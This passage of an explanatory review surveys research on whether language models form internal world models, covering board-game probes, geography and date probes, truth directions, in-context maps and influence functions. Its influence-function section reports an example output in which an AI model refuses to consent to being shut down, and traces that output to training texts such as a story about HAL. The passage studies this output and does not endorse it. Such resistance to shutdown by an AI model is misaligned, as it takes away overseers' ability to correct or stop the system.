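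The new description also made editing simpler. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding one for "empty" removed a disc almost perfectly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported similar probe results, with probes able to read about 91 per cent of squares after the first layer. Linear probes even worked on an Othello model with only one layer. Most of the board is therefore easy to compute, and the later layers are needed for the rest.

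### Other models and other games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models slower to learn the game. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, 3 to 6 per cent of their answers were wrong.

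Yuan and Søgaard replaced probes with a test of whether a linear map could align one model's activations with another's. The similarity after alignment ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work, but it is weaker in one respect, because two models can resemble each other without either representing the board. The models compared were also trained on only 20,000 games. When trained on that many synthetic games, they made an illegal next move between 24 and 38 per cent of the time, so what they shared was not yet a reliable grasp of the rules.

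The strongest Othello results all come from models trained on random games. Li and colleagues also trained a model on about 140,000 championship games, and it predicted illegal moves 5 per cent of the time. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the cause was the small number of games rather than the fact that people had played them. He trained models on the written records of 16 million chess games that people had played online, with each record read one character at a time. The larger of his two models made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and won 64 per cent of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

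Linear probes on the chess model identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, with 13 possibilities for each, compared with 75 per cent on an untrained model. To test whether the model used this representation of the board, Karvonen subtracted the vector for a piece it was about to move from its activations. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41 per cent to 92 per cent, since the unedited model often tried to move the missing piece. It also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

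The chess model also represented the players' skill, which is not shown on the board. A probe could tell weak players from strong ones 90 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent on an untrained model. Skill helps with prediction because weak and strong players choose different moves. When Karvonen started games from 20 random moves, the model won only 17 per cent of them. Adding a "high skill" vector raised this to 43 per cent. He suggests that the random opening led the model to estimate that the players were weak and to predict weak moves. If so, the model could play better than it did, and its mistaken estimate of skill made it play worse.

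In poker, part of the state is hidden, so a model can only estimate it. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em. A neural-network probe identified the type of hand, such as a pair, with about 98 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe managed about 80 per cent. With the other players' cards hidden, another probe's estimates of the chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the simulated value, explaining about a third of the variation.

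This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Othello and chess. The type of hand follows from the visible cards, so the probe may have computed it from a record of those cards. The probes also did best in the earliest layers, where the activations are closest to the input. The main experiments did not include edits, so they don't show whether the model uses either quantity to predict what players do.

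### Programs for a robot on a grid

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard designed a control for this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program had run, followed by the program. The texts never showed the grid between instructions.

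By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92 per cent of new tasks. While it wrote, probes were used to read the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it was facing and whether an obstacle was in front of it. In the second half of training, the probes' accuracy rose closely in step with the model's ability to write correct programs.

The activations might still have contained only a list of the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's state from that list. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In another they gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" made the robot step forward and "move" made it turn left. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from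 the same activations. If the model had stored only a list of instructions, a probe should have learned the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Neural network, 1 layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Neural network, 2 layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so the activations fit the true ones better. But the largest probe still scored 76 per cent when all the meanings were wrong, so a powerful probe can do a lot alone. The last column may also exaggerate the model's share, because under the reassigned meanings four of the five instructions turn the robot, rather than two, which makes its direction harder to work out in any case. This can't fully explain the gap between true and false meanings, because the gap generally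 widened as the model got better at writing programs. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty about the same, but the true meanings then had an advantage of only 2 to 6 points, perhaps because a probe can easily convert the true path into its mirror image.

Bender and Koller's concession about code with unit tests covered only systems able to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard's model had no built-in ability to do so and was trained only to predict the next token.

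### A bag of heuristics

In 2024 a group of student researchers looked for how Othello-GPT works out the board and found what seemed to be many local rules. One neuron, for example, implements the rule that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as the opponent's. The rule doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it. The students concluded that the model probably updates the board with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure.

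In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as an empty square with an opponent's disc diagonally next to it and the player's own disc beyond that.

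They then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. When that pattern made the move legal, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 29 per cent of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 9 per cent of cases. So the rules roughly describe what the neurons do, but the model usually has other ways to reach the same answer. More than half of the neurons in the layer did not fit a short rule well.

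Mitchell accepts that the model uses its internal board, but she doubts that it amounts to an abstract world model. She compares it to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which used a complicated set of circles to predict the positions of the planets fairly well. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 is no help on other squares, and the whole collection of rules would be hard to adapt to a ten-by-ten board.

Whether this counts against a world model depends on the definition. The one Li, Viégas and Wattenberg gave in 2025 requires that a simple function can read the state from the activations and that the state affects the output. Othello-GPT meets that definition regardless of how it computes the state. There is also good reason to expect the network to use many rules at once. A person would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would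 need about as many layers as there are moves to do the same, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and a large set of local rules is a plausible way to do that.

The objection has more force against the idea that the model always works from the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, most empty squares become legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, so the board played some part. But towards the end, probes read the board less accurately and the model makes more mistakes. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that the model gives to all illegal moves, rather than checking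 only its top choice. The total rose over the game to about 7 per cent by move 58.

The local rules are therefore best seen as describing how the model builds its board, and they help explain why that board is imperfect. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) calls this intermediate condition "fractured understanding", in which a network's predictions reflect real regularities but its competence is spread over many fragments that work locally instead of following from a few general principles. This fits Othello-GPT well, and it fits later evidence that the board is fragile (mentioned in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, 2026) and carries over poorly to new tasks.

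### From small worlds to large language models

The game and grid experiments show that training on next-token prediction alone can produce a representation of a state that never appears in the data, and that a model can use that representation. This refutes the general claim that a system trained only on sequences can't learn more than surface statistics. The experiments don't establish that a large language model has a similar representation of any given subject.

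Unlike a model trained on a single game, a language model has to deal with many sets of rules at once. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) brought the small experiments closer to this by training single models on two versions of Othello. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, it removes the trapped discs from the board. Probes trained on one game could edit the model's internal board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, so the models had not built a separate board for each game.

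Chawla and colleagues also trained a model on both ordinary Othello and a version with the names of the squares shuffled. A single rotation aligned the directions for the two boards almost exactly, although they had looked unrelated at first. This is good evidence that the representation is abstract in the sense that it doesn't depend on which token stands for which square. It is not the flexibility Mitchell asks for, because the model was trained on 20 million games of each version.

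When an opening was legal in two games with different rules, the model's middle layers represented which game was being played, and the researchers could change which rules the model applied by editing that representation. A model that has learned both sets of rules correctly can therefore still apply the wrong one, a simple case of misapplication.

Othello also makes learning a state unusually easy. The moves determine the board completely, and an error about one disc soon leads to a wrong prediction about which moves are legal. In ordinary text, much of the situation is never mentioned, and a model can predict most of a story without knowing which way the characters are facing. The Othello training data are also far more consistent than ordinary text, since all 20 million games follow the same few rules. A language model may read only a few thousand pages about a rare disease or a small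 town, and some of those pages may contradict one another.

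## Place, time and truth in models trained on ordinary text

Some of the facts behind ordinary text are on record, though the full situation is not. These include the coordinates of cities, the dates when historical figures died, and whether simple statements are true. Researchers can look for these facts in a large language model much as they looked for discs in Othello-GPT. The results are harder to interpret because ordinary text contains many clues about where a city like Lyon is, whereas the lists of moves used to train Othello-GPT never mention the board.

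### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected about 37,500 historical figures with their years of death, 31,000 songs, films and books with release dates, and 28,000 newspaper headlines with publication dates. They ran each name through the model, saved the activation at its last token, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

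‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A holds the activations, one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples.

They tested the probes on names that weren't used to fit them and scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that scores below 0.

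| Model | World | US | New York | Figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset, and small neural networks used as probes did little better than linear probes.

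A probe can predict locations well even if the model has no map. Suppose the model only has separate features for "in France", "in Poland" and so on. A probe for latitude could give the French feature a weight of 46 and the Polish one a weight of 52, so the spatial layout would come from the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore withheld whole countries from the probe's training. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would score 0.5. For the largest model, withholding countries raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probe tended to put a withheld country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned a spatial layout and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.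 Withholding a century of historical figures made almost no difference.

They intervened on single neurons. One neuron in the 7B model correlated at 0.77 with release dates, and holding it at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book. Switching off a "space neuron" most harmed predictions about tropical climates, and switching off another most harmed predictions where the next word was "Europe". So these neurons affect what the model writes about times and places. But the experiments didn't move a city on the probe's map and check whether the model's answers about that city changed too, which would have been equivalent to flipping a disc in Othello.

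### The co-occurrence objection

Towns in the same region tend to appear in text alongside the same currency, language, weather and neighbours. A model that only recorded which words appear together would therefore give nearby towns similar activations, and a probe could turn these similarities into a rough map.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which other words each word occurs with. He averaged the vectors for names of several words, so no network processed the names. Probes on these vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. In his replication, probes on Llama 2 7B's activations reached 0.87 for places and 0.78 for years of death.

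Part of the gap came from ambiguous names. When Barenholtz used vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name, the fit rose to 0.79 for places and 0.80 for years of death. This roughly matched Llama 2 on years of death but not on places. The median error for places was 2,448 km with the article vectors and 758 km with Llama 2. Barenholtz also found that the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places to the names of American universities, so such words together give a guide to longitude.

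His analysis also shows that a high R² can reflect little more than information about which country a place is in. A predictor that assigned every place its country's average position would score at least 0.96, better than Llama 2. Within countries, the Llama 2 probe's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that country membership could predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53, so the first probe had understated what the model contains. Static vectors accounted for only part of this. Llama 2 therefore represents some geography within countries, although it may have learned it from richer word associations.

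When a whole continent was withheld, every probe did worse than guessing the continent's average position would have. This result is worse than Gurnee and Tegmark's, partly because withholding a continent leaves a larger gap in the training data and partly because R² can be low even when a prediction has the right direction, if the distance is wrong. For withheld periods of history, Llama 2 scored 0.19 while the static vectors scored below zero, which is weak evidence of a timeline. Barenholtz concludes only that reading a property from the activations can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

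### How statistics of text produce a map

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why such maps appear. Word-vector methods choose vectors whose dot products approximate a score for each pair of words. The score is positive if the two words appear together more often than chance and negative if less often. Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Assigning the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to spring, summer, autumn and winter reproduces these scores exactly and places the seasons in order around a circle.

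Karkada and colleagues prove that something similar happens whenever the score depends only on how far apart two things are in time or space. The vectors then consist of waves, and the slowest waves are the strongest. On a timeline, the slowest wave rises from one end to the other, so a linear probe can read dates from it, and faster waves add precision. The proof covers word vectors, but the researchers found the predicted shapes in large language models too. The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted all the statistics on how often months appear with other months, because words such as "ski" and "beach" are also seasonal.

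People write about nearby places together, so co-occurrence statistics have a geographical pattern, and a model that compresses them learns some real geography. This weakens the contrast between a map and "mere" co-occurrence. Which parts of that geography the model keeps depends on what it has to predict.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines this in a setting where the best possible predictions are known. A walker on a square grid makes 20 moves and must finish where it started. It might be five cells to the right of the start after five moves, or four cells to the right after eight. In both cases, its distance from the start is a third of the number of moves left, and the odds for the next move are the same: 4/9 for left, 2/9 each for up and down, and 1/9 for right. A model that only had to predict the next move could represent both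 situations the same way, even though the odds of longer sequences of moves differ.

In the study's transformers, a linear probe could recover the elapsed time and the walker's position just after the attention step. This map of time and position was nearly identical in models trained on walkers with two possible endpoints or with obstacles in the way. Later layers converted it into probabilities for the next move, and there the models were much less similar. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time, predicted just as well without a separate stage for the map. A researcher who probes a late layer, or a different kind of network, may therefore miss a map or find only a summary of the next step.

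The training task also affects how a model represents space. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on routes through grids. The model trained on random walks developed a coordinate system and, by its middle layers, no longer relied on the record of earlier turns. Models trained to produce shortest paths relied on that record in every layer.

To tell a map from a summary of co-occurrence, researchers need to test what the representation can do. A map should give the order of towns within a country and the position of a region left out of the probe's training data. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out that longitude is a loop, so the map's eastern and western edges should also meet. Most importantly, an edit that moves a city should change its distance from Berlin, its nearest coast and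 its time zone together. The evidence on town order and left-out regions is mixed, and none of these studies of real places reports the editing test.

### True and false statements

Co-occurrence is also the main rival explanation for representations of truth, because true statements often consist of words that go together. Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed the datasets in *The Geometry of Truth* to account for this. They wrote simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger, then added versions with "not", for which the more probable statements tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France a higher probability than any other country. Another dataset contained text that was neither true nor false but had a likely or an unlikely ending.

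To find where the models might store whether a statement is true, the researchers took a prompt with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. The replacements that most changed the model's verdict were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop) and the end of the prompt. The researchers fitted their probes to the activations at the end of the statement.

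In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate at telling true statements about Spanish translations from false ones. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict. A feature for plausible text therefore can't by itself explain the transfer from numbers to translations.

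For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the model's activations for false translations and subtracted it from those for true ones. They scored the effect as 0 if it didn't change how the model classified the statements, and as 1 if the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it normally labeled true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a difference in means taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. A direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

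However, the difference between likely and unlikely text, which has nothing to do with truth, scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model. The test used translations without negations, and for such statements truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the 70B model. The causal test is therefore weaker evidence for a representation of truth, as opposed to plausibility, than the transfer between topics.

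### Where truth directions fail

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that an earlier probe, which other researchers had trained to detect false statements, did not generalize to statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest a mechanism that can be illustrated with a simplified activation, which has one entry for truth and one for how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris is in France" gives (1, 1) and "Paris is in Japan" gives (−1, −1), so the difference in means is (2, 2). Adding "not" changes the truth but not the association. "Paris is not in Japan" gives (1, −1) and "Paris is not in France" gives (−1, 1), and the probe scores both as 0. If the association were stronger, the probe would score the false negated statement above the true one. Training on statements with and without "not" gives (2, 0), so the score depends only on truth.

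In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and lined up in still later ones. Model size had a similar effect. In the 7B model, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface details such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements had opposite truth directions, and in the 70B model they shared one. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent truth more abstractly, though they studied only one family of models.

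Their statements were also simple and uncontroversial, so the direction might represent whether a statement is commonly believed rather than whether it is true. A lie detector based on it could fail on popular misconceptions.

### Layouts described in a prompt

A model learns facts about Paris during training, but it often has to handle situations that first appear in the prompt. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the spatial relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence states it.

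Their test of whether directions combine is more informative. If the model has spatial axes, the direction for "above and left" should be close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". In the full activation space, the angle between the combined direction and the sum averaged about 67 degrees. It fell to about 6 degrees when the researchers kept only the few dimensions along which the activations varied most. So only a small part of the activation behaves like a coordinate system. The researchers also added these directions to activations and concluded that the model uses them, but they counted any output containing the right spatial word as a success, so an edit that merely made the word "above" more likely would pass.

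In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) told models that Alice has a daughter Beth and that Beth has a daughter Carol. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers then replaced the activation for the first "Beth" with the one for "Eve" from a prompt in which Eve is the daughter of Daisy. The model treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. If the activation had stored "has mother Daisy", the model should have named Daisy as Eve's mother, so it must represent a person's place in the family separately from their name. However, it mostly stored the relationships as separate links and combined them when a question required it, rather than giving each person a position in one overall layout.

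### Maps that models form but don't use

Separate links may not be enough when the layout matters. In 2025 Core Francisco Park and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave language models a list of the words visited on a long random walk over it. The models' activations for the words gradually came to match the grid, with neighbouring words closer together.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use such a map. Four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, reliably continued a walk with a neighbouring word when they could do so immediately. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate turn, although their activations matched the grid just as well.

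In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it. On a grid of 16 words, the models got about 40 per cent right. Some models got more than 75 per cent right when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the failure. The activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

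They also gave the harder task to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the strongest models of 2025, which could reason at length before answering. Some of the reasoning models did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models checked made almost no errors once they had the coordinates. Qin and colleagues' finding may help to explain why the coordinates made such a difference. A walk shows which words are neighbours but not which neighbour is below, and a collection of separate links doesn't settle that without an overall layout.

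Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, found that models do use the map when they are first shown solved problems. The model was given up to 32 of these, each with its own walk and with the words assigned to different cells, so that the model could not copy the answers. This improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. It helped even when the solved problems used a different shape of grid.

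Probes identified neighbouring words equally well with and without the solved problems, so the solved problems had not made the map more accurate. But they had moved it to a nearly perpendicular set of directions, so a probe trained on activations recorded with them failed on activations recorded without them. Compared with removing random directions, removing the map's directions harmed predictions more when the solved problems were present than when they were absent. The move apparently put the map where later layers could use it. Failure on Lepori and colleagues' task therefore doesn't show that a model can't use what it has represented, since a different prompt may be enough to let it do so.

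### Mazes and changes of viewpoint

Tests of behaviour also find that success depends on how a problem is presented. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 to 86 per cent of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16 to 34 per cent when it showed the maze as a visual grid. A model that turned both versions into the same internal map should do about equally well, unless it misread the grid. The models also failed to build on earlier answers about the same maze, even though their written reasoning covered nearly all the relevant information. The study included several small, cheap models from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

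Probes also do much worse on similar tasks than on world geography. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial quantities reached an R² of at most 0.37 to 0.40, and the representations were short-lived and had little influence on the models' decisions. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) found that models given written descriptions of scenes answered local questions well but had trouble keeping the whole scene consistent. Explicit reasoning helped considerably.

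*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) traces one such failure inside the models. When a text described an observer turning around, the models' activations contained the observer's viewpoint, but the models had trouble connecting it to what the observer would see and gave wrong answers. Fine-tuning only the relevant attention components improved the answers without damaging the models' other abilities.

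## What changes as models grow

In the Llama 2 family, researchers could predict places and dates more accurately from the activations of larger models, and those models' direction for truth depended less on wording. Growth could be making representations more accurate. It could also be making them more abstract, so that texts with the same meaning produce similar activations whatever their wording. Or it could be making the representations of different models more alike, which is possible even if the models share the same errors. The effect of size is hard to isolate because developers usually train larger models on more text.

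### Tracing an output back to its training texts

One way to study how a model generalises is to ask which training texts made a given output more likely. The direct test would be to remove one text, train the model again and compare the results, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of texts. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect from the finished model:

influence of text z on an output = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

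Here ∇L(z) lists how the loss on text z changes with each of the model's weights, and training on z moves the weights in the opposite direction. ∇f lists how the log-probability of the output changes with each weight. The influence is positive if training on z moves the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely. The Hessian matrix, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves. It accounts for the other texts, since a weight moves less if changing it would greatly raise the loss on them.

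Suppose a model has a single weight, its estimate of an average, and the training data are 2, 4 and 6. The estimate is 4. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1, and the slope of the loss on a new example of 8 is 4 − 8 = −4. The influence on the estimate is 4. Each example counts for a third of the average loss, so the predicted change is 4/3, for a new estimate of 5.33. The true average of all four numbers is 5. The formula assumes that one extra example makes only a tiny difference, which is more realistic with millions of texts.

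For a language model, H has as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers have to approximate it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found a way to do this for models with up to 52 billion weights. They then searched at least ten million training sequences for those that most influenced particular outputs.

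In one of these outputs, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing". One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America and another about an Israeli coalition government. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence came from a story in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. These shared few words with the output but had a similar theme.

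The pattern was the same when the assistant rejected a proposed trade-off between being helpful and being harmless. The smaller model's top sequence was about parody and happened to contain the phrase "a race to the bottom", which the assistant had used. The larger model's top sequence discussed how to design the goals of an AI system. But when the output was the simple fact that inflation is often measured by the Consumer Price Index, the top sequences for both models contained the relevant information. Translating a text into another language also reduced its influence less in larger models.

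Surprisingly, this abstraction did not extend to the order of phrases. A training text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. In the reverse order, its influence fell almost to zero. For example, a text that names a city and then its country would help the model name the country when given the city, but would hardly help it name the city when given the country.

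A great many texts contributed to each of these outputs, and no single text explains any of them. An influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the text to the training data would multiply the output's probability by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model. The story about Hal is best read as an example of the kind of text that mattered.

### Later checks on influence functions

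The largest model in that study was far smaller than the best models of 2023, and later research has raised doubts about the method. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in the approximation and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. Grosse and colleagues had warned that the method estimates what happens while the weights stay close to their current values. It would therefore miss a training text's role in reorganising the model's representations, which is the kind of effect that matters most here.

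Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked the method by retraining. They removed from the training data every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern and trained a second model on the rest. They looked at test items that only the first model got right, which it had presumably learned to answer from the removed sentences. For patterns such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30 per cent in the model trained on the most text, and for facts it was at most 35 per cent.

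Many of the influential sentences without reflexives were also relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, has a pronoun that matches "boy". In models trained on more text, a smaller share of the influential sentences contained reflexives, and more were related sentences like this one. This resembles the shift from shared words to shared themes, on a far smaller scale. It could also mean that the method finds the right sentences less often as models grow, since a plain keyword search found the reflexives every time.

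Retraining is practical only for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 retrained models to validate a similar study of grammar, but its language model had only 67 million parameters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data have correlated effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, which suggests that size makes less difference than the story about Hal implies. But both models are smaller than the 810-million-parameter model that relied on shared words. The change from words to themes is plausible, but the evidence for it at large scale still comes mainly from one family of models and a few outputs.

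### Grammar, directions and languages

Another test of abstraction is whether a model can transfer a rule to new material. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models translate sentences from one artificial language into another. They first trained a model on a task with one set of words, then fine-tuned it on a second task with the same grammar but entirely different words. The fine-tuning examples were too simple to reveal the full grammar, so a model could do well on the harder test sentences only if it had learned the rules from the first task.

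A version of Google's T5 model got 18.7 per cent of the test sentences right without training on the first task and 71.9 per cent with it. For a version of GPT-2, the figures were 8.0 and 47.9 per cent. As a control, the researchers kept the first task's words but reversed their order in the translations. Training on this version didn't help either model, so the gain came from the grammar, not extra training. They also report that larger models and more data improved this kind of transfer, though the models in the main experiment had fewer than 400 million parameters.

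In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could connect words to a simple world described in the prompt. They wrote out small grids of numbers with one position marked, labelled some of them "left", and asked for the label of a grid with the mark on the other side. They did the same with colours, written as amounts of red, green and blue. They rotated some of the grids, which made it harder to succeed by recalling a familiar layout. Smaller models from the GPT-2 family struggled, whereas the largest GPT-3 model learned the labels it was shown and could also apply several that it wasn't shown. This suggests that the larger model had already learned how directions relate to each other, and how colours do, and needed only a few examples to connect the words to them. But the test measured only answers, so a smaller model might have had similar representations and failed to use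 them.

In Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers gave Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which internal features were active. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku, and it was highest in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced Haiku's features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", Haiku gave a synonym instead of an antonym in all three languages, so it was using the shared features. With only two models, however, the comparison can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as the amount of text in each language or the quality of the dictionary used to find the features.

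### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If larger models depend less on wording, they might also depend less on whether they learned from text or from other data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as images and text, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with images and texts as the shadows.

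To test the idea, they compared language models with vision models on pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A picture and a caption produce activations in different spaces, so one can't subtract one from the other. But one can ask whether the two models agree on which items are similar. For each item i, the researchers found the k pictures that the vision model places closest to picture i, and the k captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score is the average overlap:

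score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nᵢ(vision) ∩ Nᵢ(language)| / k

An item scores 0.2 if two of the ten pictures nearest to its picture belong to the same items as two of the ten captions nearest to its caption. With 1,024 items and ten neighbors, unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average.

Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. Among 78 vision models they compared separately, the most capable had closely similar representations, while those of the weak ones varied. They give three reasons to expect models to become more alike as they improve. Few representations work well for many tasks, so a model that has to handle more tasks has fewer options. A larger model can represent more functions, so it is more likely to be able to reach the best one. Neural networks also tend to find simple solutions,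 and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size, which would keep large models from each settling on a different complicated solution.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some models learn by telling pairs of things that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity between two representations in such a model approaches, up to a constant,

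log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance would predict, the value is log 4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching descriptions do, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same similarities.

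Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. A picture can have many captions, none of which records everything in it, and no picture is equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and predict that agreement between language and vision models can't go beyond the information that texts and pictures share. They note that the highest score between the two kinds of model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

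### Correcting for width and depth

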